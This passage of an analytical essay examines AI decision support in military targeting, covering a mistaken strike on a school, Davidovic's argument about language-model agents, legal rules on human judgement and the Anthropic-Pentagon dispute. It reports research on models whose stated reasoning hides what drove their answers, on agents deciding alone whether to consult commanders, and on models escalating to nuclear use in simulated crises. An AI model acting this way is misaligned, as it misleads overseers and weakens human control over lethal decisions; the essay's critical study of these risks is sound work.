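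The effect of reversing the evidence depends on what the approver could see. If the file held only the military label, reading it more carefully would not have revealed the children, and the failure would lie mainly with whoever decided what went into it. If the file included the 2018 image of the football pitch, or the December 2025 images showing dozens of people in the courtyard, the approver disregarded evidence about as clear as the bread in the back of the commander's truck.

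Commanders seem to have known how old much of the intelligence was. They approved targets based on old records and presumably would have approved them with fresh ones too, so their decision did not depend on the records' age. The pressure to produce targets may have decided it instead. The UN mission reached a similar legal conclusion, that the US knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. That finding concerns the US as a whole and does not show what the person who approved the strike knew.

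The public accounts do not establish who gave approval, how long that person had, whether a warning appeared beside this target, or whether Claude summarised any of the intelligence on it. The two missiles reportedly hit about 40 minutes apart, and it is not known whether anyone looked at the damage in between or could still have stopped the second missile. Investigators have interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, so the Pentagon may already have some of the answers.

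### Why so many checks could fail together

Everyone involved could assume that somebody or something else had checked the site. The analyst who recorded the changes in 2019 may have thought the note would reach the people who kept the targeting database. Staff who prepared the list could expect Maven to catch outdated records, while Palantir regarded data quality as the government's job. A commander could reasonably assume that lawyers and analysts had examined a target that had been on file for years. Only the expectation about Maven comes from the officials' accounts. The other assumptions are guesses, though none would have seemed foolish at the time.

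Suppose five reviewers each catch 80 per cent of wrong targets. If they work independently, a wrong target gets past all five about once in 3,000 times (0.2⁵). If four of them trust the first, it gets through one time in five. If all five rely on software that does not perform the check, it gets through every time. The approver may be unable to tell these cases apart, because five people have signed the file each time.

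The Chinese embassy in Belgrade was bombed after reviewers relied on one another. In Minab, some staff seem to have relied on a check that did not exist. Replacing reviewers with software could make it harder to keep checks independent. Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, citing The Intercept, reports that service members now use Maven and another AI system to assess the civilian surroundings of targets. If Maven bases that assessment on the old records it uses for the target list, it may repeat the mistake.

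Another reviewer with the same file would probably not have saved the school. Somebody needed to check the building's current use in a source other than the targeting database. An internet search and a look at a recent satellite image might take ten minutes per target, or about 167 hours for 1,000 targets, which is one eight-hour shift for 21 people. Palantir's new functions may do part of this faster, but staff need to know exactly which errors those functions can detect. Otherwise, each outdated record that Maven flags may encourage staff to assume that it has flagged them all.

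## Language-model agents that choose what people see

Before the Minab strike, people decided which intelligence records to update first. A language-model agent (a language model that plans steps, uses tools and keeps a memory to pursue a goal) could make such choices instead. If agents take over most of the searching and sorting that staff do now, an approver will mainly see what an agent has selected.

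### Finding a hostage in one of several trucks

Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, imagines a commander who thinks that one of several trucks is carrying a hostage. The commander tells an agent so in ordinary language and asks it to work out which truck. Several of Davidovic's examples, put together, suggest how the agent might proceed:

1. It splits the request into sub-goals, such as locating every truck and looking for signs of the hostage.
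2. It tasks sensors, for example by sending a drone to a truck that the cameras can barely see.
3. It reconciles conflicting reports. If radar gives a speed of 45 mph and a camera gives 38, the agent infers that both are probably measuring the same truck, from different angles and with different delays.
4. It searches all the data together and finds that three cameras caught a little blue on one truck, which matches the hostage's clothes.
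5. It consults its memory. If shade from trees has distorted colours in this area before, it may use another kind of sensor to check.
6. It judges whether it has enough evidence, and then keeps searching, reports the likeliest truck or asks a person.

Older software can look only for what its programmers anticipated, such as a vehicle crossing a perimeter. A commander cannot tell it halfway through an operation that she now cares about a hostage.

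Older software also asks for help according to fixed rules. A rule might send every identification below 90 per cent confidence to an analyst. Officers can read such a rule, test it and argue about the number. An agent can decide case by case whether to ask. It might be 80 per cent sure that an object is a truck, send a second drone, reach 92 per cent and report its answer without consulting anyone. This may well be an improvement, since it spares the analyst a needless query. But the commander sees only the 92 per cent, and doesn't learn that there was a doubt or how the agent resolved it.

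Davidovic adds that even if programmers write down when the agent must ask, a language model may still have to interpret the instruction. For simple conditions, programmers can use ordinary code instead, for example to block every nomination until a person has opened the video. This is much harder for a rule such as "ask if civilians may be present", because something has to judge whether they may be.

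### The argument that final approval is not enough

Davidovic argues that some uses of agents are incompatible with the human judgement that governments and scholars say they want. Her argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Combining data and analysing intelligence largely determine why forces strike one target and not another.
2. When an agent does this work, much of the judgement involved moves from people to the system.
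3. Whatever else the demand for human judgement means, that judgement must at least be a key part of what explains and justifies the outcome.
4. Using agents for this work in lethal operations therefore fails the demand, even if a person approves each strike.

The second premise rests on four features of agents. They have initiative, so they choose what further evidence to collect and whether to consult anyone. They interpret instructions and reports in ways that are hard to inspect. They pursue goals by setting themselves tasks that the commander never mentioned. They also have a memory that changes as they work, so an agent might treat two trucks differently even though they look identical to the commander. She could not easily tell whether the agent had information she lacked or had made a mistake.

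Davidovic deliberately keeps the third premise modest. She means the things people would mention first if asked why events turned out as they did. International proposals require more than this, so a use of agents that falls short of her minimum would presumably fall short of theirs too.

However, which parts of an explanation are key depends on the question. If someone asks why the army struck a truck at all that morning, the answer may be that the commander had ordered a search for rocket crews. The question that matters to the driver is why the army struck this truck and not the one behind it, and the answer may be that the agent put this one first. The argument is much stronger for the second question.

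The premises also show only that the agent's work is a key part of the explanation, and an explanation can have more than one key part. If the commander looks at the video, sees bread and refuses to fire, her judgement explains why the driver is alive. To reach the conclusion, Davidovic also has to show that the people who design, supervise or approve contribute too little, which she tries to do in her replies to three objections.

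### Designers, supervisors and approvers

The first objection is that people exercise judgement when they design and test the agent. *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI based military system* similarly argues that human agency has to run through a system's whole life because it cannot depend only on the end of the targeting process. Davidovic accepts that people need not decide at every step. But an agent revises its plans as circumstances change, so she thinks neither its developers' intentions nor the commander's would explain a particular result.

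That seems right about a particular truck but less right about whole classes of outcomes. If developers made the agent pass on every report of a child near a target, and it reliably did so, their decision would be a large part of why commanders heard about children.

Someone could also watch the agent while it works, but Davidovic argues that it would take too many steps too quickly for a person to follow without another AI system. She leaves open whether that system would be enough, but points out that the supervisor would be judging how the agent worked rather than what it saw. He might confirm that the agent had checked every camera and followed its procedures, and still not know that the patch of blue was a tarpaulin.

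The third objection is that a person makes the final decision. Davidovic answers with a comparison. A police officer tells a prosecutor that someone resembling the accused was near a murder and that the accused owns the same type of gun, but leaves out a video that gives the accused an alibi. The prosecutor then charges an innocent man. Although the prosecutor signed the papers, the officer's omission is the main reason for the charge. Davidovic argues that a commander who reasons from data that an agent selected is in the same position as the prosecutor.

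The comparison works because the missing video settles the case and the prosecutor doesn't know that it exists. If she had watched it and charged the man anyway, the error would be hers. So the example shows only that final approval is empty when the approver cannot find out what is missing. A commander with her own access to the drone feed, and time to watch it, is better placed than the prosecutor. But she may not have that time, since armed forces want agents largely for their speed.

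### Human staffs filter too

Davidovic may underrate the further objection that if filtering empties the approver's judgement, it does so whether a person or an AI agent does the filtering. The police officer who withheld the alibi was human. Analysts, lawyers and aides have always decided what commanders see, and the staff who chose the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as a target misled their superiors without an AI agent.

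Davidovic could reply that when people filter the evidence, a person's judgement still explains the outcome, though it may not be the approver's. Investigators can also question the people who did the filtering. War on the Rocks notes that the review of a mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021 reconstructed what the analysts saw and assumed, which is how militaries learn from targeting failures. Investigators can't reconstruct this if nobody can follow how an AI system came to nominate a target.

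The reply saves the third premise, but it changes the purpose of the argument. It is a reason to want an accountable person somewhere in the process, but not to expect that human staff would inform the approver better. The people in the truck would be safer with whichever filter was less likely to lose the evidence of bread. A tired staff with 10,000 reports could easily lose more of it than an agent would, though nobody seems to have published a comparison.

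*Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) describes agency as distributed between people and machines along a spectrum. A spectrum fits the cases above better than a sharp line between judgement that counts and judgement that does not. An agent displaces little human judgement when it summarises reports for an analyst who also reads the originals, but a great deal when it chooses the sensors, the reports and the shortlist. In the latter case, Davidovic's conclusion is hard to reject.

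How to respond is also disputed. Davidovic rejects a ban as unrealistic because language-model agents are already widely used, and suggests relying less on human approval and more on testing and technical limits. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) instead calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. That would cover far more than agents, including the object-recognition software whose risks Davidovic thinks people can meaningfully reduce.

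### What is in use and what is planned

The Pentagon's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 made agents a priority. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, listed seven projects in it. One of them, Agent Network, is to develop agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The department called for first demonstrations within six months. It also told staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means how well an AI system does what people intend.

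Agent Network launched on 25 June. Work will start with military decision-making and "predictive targeting", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*. The Department of War's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, says agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". It promises rigorous testing during development and fielding, but reports no results and no use in an operation.

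The announcement also says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". As with the commander's truck, whether that is true depends on whether a person who picks from a shortlist counts as having selected the target.

*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, as saying that Maven helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran. Maven includes a language model, but these figures do not show that an agent tasked sensors or decided when to consult a person, so the war is not good evidence of what agents do. Davidovic notes that there is also no public evidence of a language-model agent central to Lattice, a system from the defence company Anduril that combines data from thousands of sensors.

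Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, the head of the agency that analyses satellite imagery for the Pentagon, said that Maven would begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June 2026, according to an article reposted by SoylentNews. He added that no human would take part in preparing or sending it. It is unclear whether this happened on time, or whether the software would count as an agent.

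In MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank says that his command uses agents to operate, defend and attack networks. Staff decide task by task what an agent may do alone and what a person must check. For now a human is in the loop for every task, but the command plans to loosen this as agents prove reliable. People still decide when an agent must ask for approval, and Davidovic worries most about agents making that decision themselves.

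*The agentic database and military command*, from the American military's Institute for National Strategic Studies, calls the commercial model of agents as "primary drivers" fundamentally inappropriate for military command. It argues for systems that assist human judgement without displacing it.

### Why a written explanation may not help

An agent could give reasons along with its answer. It might write that the hostage is probably in the third truck, because three cameras show blue cloth and the truck left a known hideout at dawn. The commander could check both statements and find them true without having examined what led the agent to choose the third truck.

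Researchers call a model's stated reasoning faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes an early demonstration that stated reasoning may not be faithful. When researchers slipped a suggested wrong answer into a question or changed the order of the options, the models' answers shifted, but their stated reasoning did not mention the cause. In the hostage case, if an analyst had typed "probable" beside the third truck by mistake, the agent could follow that label but give the cloth as its reason.

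*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that leading models of the time also reasoned unfaithfully when nobody had planted a hint. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports each with a different argument. For example, an agent might agree that the hostage is more likely to be in the first truck than the third, citing the route, and also agree that the third is more likely than the first, citing the cloth. A commander who asked only one of these questions would receive a coherent case. Models that reasoned at length before answering were more faithful, but not entirely so.

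An explanation can also mislead by omission. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes work showing that models can appear faithful while leaving out key factors. It cites evidence that a model's internal notes may be more faithful than the text it shows the user, which is probably all that a commander in a hurry would read.

The recommendation may still be right, and people also give tidy reasons for choices they made on other grounds. But a fluent explanation can persuade people whether the recommendation is right or wrong, much as inaccurate claims did in the persuasion experiments.

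*Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more consistent with themselves, describes a better test than reading the explanation. The tester changes the factors that the model called decisive and checks whether its answer changes as its reasoning implies. If the agent still picks the third truck after someone removes the blue from the images, the blue did not decide the matter. Nobody can rerun an officer's decision with altered evidence, but it is possible with software if someone has saved the data and the agent's memory as they were. The people who built the agent would have to make this possible in advance, and the test would take several runs because the answer may vary by chance.

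### Advice in a simulated nuclear crisis

Language models can also advise headquarters on whether to escalate a conflict. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A model could still influence such a decision by drafting the options.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. The table shows how often each model reached different levels of escalation, as a share of the times it played.

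| Model | At least as far as tactical nuclear use | At least as far as threatening a strategic nuclear strike | Full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

In the last column, 7 per cent is a single case, because each model played only 14 sides. In both of GPT-5.2's cases, the model chose a lower, though already extreme, step, and a feature of the game that simulated accidents raised it to full nuclear war.

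Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. But the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other details.

None of the models ever chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder, even when losing. This may be the most relevant result for a headquarters, because officers who saw only the actions that such a model recommended would never see a concession.

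Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used a simpler test on a larger scale. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied the country and the wording to produce 9,514 questions, and put each one to eight models five times, for about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, models chose between taking no forceful action, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons.

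Depending on the model, 8 to 23 per cent of responses chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Almost all of these were threats, and every model chose actual use less than 2 per cent of the time. These models look far more restrained than those in Payne's games, but Payne's results measure the highest level of escalation a model reached over many turns against an opponent who was also escalating, while the benchmark results measure single recommendations.

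In otherwise identical scenarios, models also chose a nuclear option more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of the time) than when advising the United States (10 per cent). Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because some states have doctrines that threaten early nuclear use.

The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 per cent of the time, and the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers to 24 per cent of the questions. Suppose a model would recommend a nuclear threat in 40 per cent of its answers to some question. If two officers each asked it once, there would be a 48 per cent chance (2 × 0.4 × 0.6) that only one of them received that advice, and neither would have any sign that the model could have answered differently. An officer who asked five times would see both kinds of answer about 91 per cent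 of the time. The most consistent model on escalation was also the one that chose nuclear use most often, so consistency does not imply restraint.

The fixed answer options limit what these numbers show, because real advisers can also propose private talks or ask for more information. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, models picked it 19 per cent of the time. No human experts answered the same questions, so nobody knows whether they would have been more cautious or consistent than the models. The results also apply only to the versions tested. Under its strategy, the Pentagon aims to give its forces the latest models within 30 days of public release, so a headquarters could start taking advice from a new model before anyone had measured how it behaves.

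## What law and policy require of the human, and who answers for a wrong strike

No treaty deals specifically with software that nominates targets or drafts a commander's options. The law of armed conflict still applies, because it regulates attacks regardless of the machines used to prepare them. Governments have also written newer rules about human judgement in the use of force, but the most prominent ones concern autonomous weapons and do not cover most decision-support systems.

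### The duty to verify a target

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from fighters, to avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and to take precautions before and during an attack.

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires precautions from "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Under Article 52, if they doubt whether the enemy is using a school or a house for military purposes, they must presume that it is not.

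The United States and Iran signed the protocol but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign. The ICRC regards the main precautions as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the protocol.

Article 57 places its duties on people and does not mention their tools. It therefore covers a commander whether she launches an autonomous weapon or approves a strike on a truck that software has proposed as a target. It also covers the planners who decide how many such targets she must review in an hour.

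How much she has to do depends on what "feasible" means. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it said it understood the word to mean "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. Soldiers under rocket fire may be able to check very little. A commander with a live drone feed and ten quiet minutes can look at the video, so she probably has to. The article sets no minimum time per target, and an army could argue that its officers could spare only 20 seconds. That argument is much weaker if the army itself chose the date of the attack and the number of targets.

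The article also does not require an approver to examine all the evidence personally. Commanders have always relied on reports, and courts judge them by what they could reasonably have known. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg considered General Lothar Rendulic's destruction of much of northern Norway. It thought in hindsight that the destruction had been unnecessary, but acquitted him on that charge because, given what he knew, he had honestly believed it was necessary.

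By that standard, an officer who approved a strike on the school in Minab after reading only that it was a naval facility might have met her duty, while whoever let the record go unchecked might not have. Her approval would be much harder to defend if she knew that the record was old and that there was time to have it checked. Under the law, the failure can therefore lie with someone much earlier in the process than the approver, but only if somebody can establish who knew what.

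### What the Pentagon's directive covers

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 (*DoDD 3000.09*, 2023). It requires developers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

This is a rule about design, so a weapon can comply even if its operator never uses the judgement that the design allows. "Appropriate" is also open to interpretation. In a 2018 white paper, the US government called it "a flexible term" and said the right level of judgement could differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. People have to decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, with appropriate care and within the law, but the operator need not control it by hand. A commander who thought hard about those questions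 before launching an autonomous weapon could comply without seeing the target.

The directive does require some demanding checks. Developers must test the weapons in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt, and test them again if machine learning changes how they operate. Senior officials must approve certain weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them, although the deputy secretary can waive this review if the military need is urgent.

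However, the directive excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". If a missile launcher's own software points out the commander's truck, the directive covers the launcher, because it defines semi-autonomous weapons to include those that cue possible targets to an operator. If separate software such as Maven finds the truck and an officer sends its coordinates to the same launcher, the directive still covers the launcher but apparently not the software that chose the truck, even though the commander's decision and the danger to the driver are the same.

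The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, are broader and call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" in the use of any AI. But they do not create a comparable senior review for decision-support software.

The directive may soon change. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the defence secretary to update it within 90 days and review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by late November. An update would cover more targeting software if it widened the definition of "weapon system", but not if it changed only the wording about judgement, because the existing exclusion would still apply.

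The Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine in April but did not publish it. Bloomberg reporters read it. Their article *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, carried by NDTV, quotes the doctrine's forecast of "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine contrasts these with current practice, in which a human initiates actions. Such systems would put people on the loop instead of in it. The forecast comes from a chapter on the future of targeting and doesn't authorise any particular system. Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

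The Senate, meanwhile, was considering a limit that would cover decision support. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a version of the annual defence bill that would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The wording is nearly the same as the directive's, but it applies to planning, which is what Maven is mostly used for. The bill had not yet reached the Senate floor. It did not explain what that judgement would involve, so an officer who signed a thousand nominations in a day could claim to have exercised it.

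### Two more years of talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts drafted elements of a possible agreement, which call for "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The group did not settle whether the agreement would be binding.

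The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that states gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal status it should have. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, but his disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" because states had at last agreed to develop a text and had not ruled out making it binding. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity.

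About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single objection can block a new rule. In a UN General Assembly committee in October, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations. The committee needs only a majority, but its votes cannot bind the countries that object.

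The treaty talks described in Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) concern only autonomous weapons, so even a binding treaty would probably not affect most of the software now used in targeting. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. The second ban would cover a drone that chose and killed a man by itself, but not a system like Lavender that chose the same man if an officer approved the strike after 20 seconds. A strict ban could even encourage an army to have someone hurriedly approve strikes by a weapon that would otherwise be illegal.

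The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares the American phrase with the broader wording that Britain and NATO have chosen. The British and NATO policies cover military AI in general, not only weapons.

| Rule or proposal | Key words | Does it reach separate decision-support software? |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I, Article 57 | "everything feasible to verify" | Yes, through the duties of the people who use it |
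| US Directive 3000.09 | "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Apparently not |
| UN experts' draft | "context-appropriate human judgment and control" | No |
| US Senate defence bill | "appropriate levels of human judgment" in planning attacks | Yes, if it became law |
| British defence policy | "appropriate human oversight" | Yes |
| NATO principles | "appropriate levels of judgment and care" | Yes |

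The word "appropriate" appears in five of the six phrases. It lets one policy cover both a missile interceptor that must fire within seconds and an air campaign that staff plan over months, which is a sensible aim. But it also lets an army change how much an officer really decides without breaking the rule. None of the phrases gives her a minimum amount of time or a right to see the original evidence.

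### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over whether a company could restrict lawful uses of its model. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises the company's account. The department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers. In September 2025 it insisted on having the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it gave up every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

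The Pentagon rejected the two remaining limits. On 4 March 2026 Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, which stopped defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. The company challenged each designation in a separate court.

The company won the first case in August, when a federal judge in California struck down one designation. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's account, the judge found that the designation was invalid under the statute and was an unconstitutional attempt to punish the company for speaking publicly about AI policy.

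Anthropic lost the second case on 25 September, when a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions. But Anthropic admitted that it builds restrictions into Claude, and the judges thought the department could reasonably fear that the company might use those restrictions to block work the department considered authorised and necessary. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after delivery. The court found it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send out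 updates.

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the ruling extended a law about hostile foreign suppliers so that it could apply to any contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. Meanwhile, the Pentagon may continue removing Claude from its systems.

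Each side has a reasonable worry about control. An officer could lose a tool in the middle of an operation because an unelected company disapproved of the task. But "all lawful uses" is a weak limit where the law has few specific rules about AI, and a supplier may know better than its customer where its product fails.

Critics of a ban on fully autonomous weapons object that it does not restrict decision support, and the same objection applies to Anthropic's limit. The two sides were not arguing about whether Claude could help a person choose targets. Press accounts of the war with Iran describe Claude doing anything from summarising documents to ranking targets. None of these uses would have broken a rule against lethal autonomous warfare as long as someone approved each strike, so Claude could have given commanders the same help even if Anthropic had won the dispute on every point.

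The company could fairly reply that a limit can be worth having even if it doesn't solve every problem. A supplier can also check more easily whether a weapon fires without approval than whether an officer thought properly before giving it. But the two limits did not ensure that humans would exercise judgement in targeting.

### When a score counts as the decision

European civil law has gone further in examining what happens before a person signs off on a decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to face decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. A company might seem able to avoid this rule by having an employee sign the decision.

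The Court of Justice of the European Union limited that escape in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it her score, and she asked the agency how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA answered only in general terms because it considered the method a trade secret. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

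The court disagreed and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have to ask the lender to explain a method it didn't know, and the agency that knew the method would not have to explain it to her.

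The ruling can be applied to the case of the loan officer who refused an applicant with 580 points because her bank's cut-off was 600. If she and her colleagues nearly always follow the score, the outside firm's calculation of the 580 legally counts as a decision, even though she signs the form. If they regularly phone employers and approve applicants who score below the cut-off, the firm can argue that it only gave advice. The court's test is similar to asking what would have happened if the recommendation had been reversed, but it concerns the lender's general practice rather than one officer's thinking.

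Credit scores remain legal under the ruling. Companies may still make automated decisions when a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents, provided there are safeguards. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. The applicant may then face an officer who again reads the same score, so she needs someone with the authority and information to reach a different decision.

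A military version of the rule would treat the software's nomination of a target as the decision whenever the people approving it draw strongly on it. An army that approved 99 per cent of what its software proposed would have to justify the software's choices, not just show that people had signed off on them. A high approval rate might only mean that the software was good, but the army would have to show that it was. No such rule exists for armed forces, and the data-protection regulation does not cover national security.

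### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The overseer must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

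When certain systems identify a person from a distance by their face or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. There are some exceptions for police and border work.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires more of designers than the US Defense Department's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" does. It describes what the overseer must be able to do, so a regulator could test whether a bank's software lets a loan officer reverse a score or explains what the score leaves out. But being able to override a score doesn't help an applicant whom the software has left off the officer's list.

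The duty to provide this oversight was due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law that came into force in July postponed it until 2 December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. From December 2027, a European applying for a loan will therefore have a more detailed legal guarantee of human oversight than a driver whose truck is flagged by an army's software.

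One argument for the exemption is that humanitarian law already governs armed forces and a civilian regulator could not easily inspect secret systems. That is a fair reason to have separate rules and supervisors, but not to make the military rules so much less precise about what the overseer has to understand.

### The responsibility gap

A strike may still go wrong when everyone has followed the rules on what the human must do, and people will want to know who should answer for it.

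Andreas Matthias named the "responsibility gap" in 2004. He started from the familiar idea that a person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it and can foresee, at least roughly, how it will behave. The maker of an ordinary machine can meet this condition, and so can a user who has read the instructions. But a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may follow rules that no programmer wrote and no user can read. Its makers and users then have too little control to be fairly blamed, and the machine cannot be blamed either. Matthias thought that society would have to stop using such machines or accept that nobody was responsible for some harms.

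In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war. He imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have surrendered, and considered who might be to blame:

- The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could choose wrong targets. If it really makes its own choices, they could not have predicted or controlled this one.
- The commander who sent it out accepted a risk, but Sparrow thought it unfair to hold her responsible for choices that she could not control.
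- The machine made the choice, but punishing it makes no sense, because it cannot suffer.

Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death. He concluded that using an autonomous weapon would be wrong, much as it is wrong to send children to fight, because both act with some independence but cannot bear full responsibility.

The argument is weakest when applied to the commander. People are often responsible for risks they knowingly take, even if they can't control the result. A man who releases an aggressive dog in a playground can't choose which child it bites, but most people would blame him for the bite. A commander seems to be in a similar position if she uses a weapon that she knows may attack people who have surrendered. A gap in responsibility is more plausible when everyone took reasonable care and nobody could have expected the failure.

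A gap in responsibility can remain even when a person using decision support approves the strike. If she had no way to detect the error that led to a wrong strike, her signature shows who approved it but not why it happened, and investigators could easily mistake her approval for the explanation.

### Blaming the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame when a complicated system fails, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers.

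One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control-room light went out, which the operators took to mean that the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the system had signalled it to close. The operators then cut the flow of emergency cooling water, which made the accident much worse. They did make a serious mistake, but the designers had given them a light that didn't show whether the valve was actually closed.

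Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the aircraft's speed, and the autopilot switched off. The pilots had to fly by hand with confusing instrument readings, and one of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. Pilots who let automation do most of the flying get less practice at flying by hand, the skill they need most when the automation fails.

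Matthias and Sparrow worried that nobody would be to blame, while Elish worries that the wrong person will be blamed. Either can happen when responsibility for a bad strike is spread among a threshold, an old database and a rushed schedule. An inquiry may find no one person at fault, or it may blame the officer who pressed the button because hers is the only name on the approval.

Elish warns that being the last person to act is poor evidence of having had the most control. Operators can still be at fault, and a commander who ignores clear video of bread deserves blame, whoever designed her screen. But ordering an army to keep a human in the loop could even create more crumple zones, if the order makes that human responsible without providing the time or information needed to decide.

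### Commanders, states and shared blame

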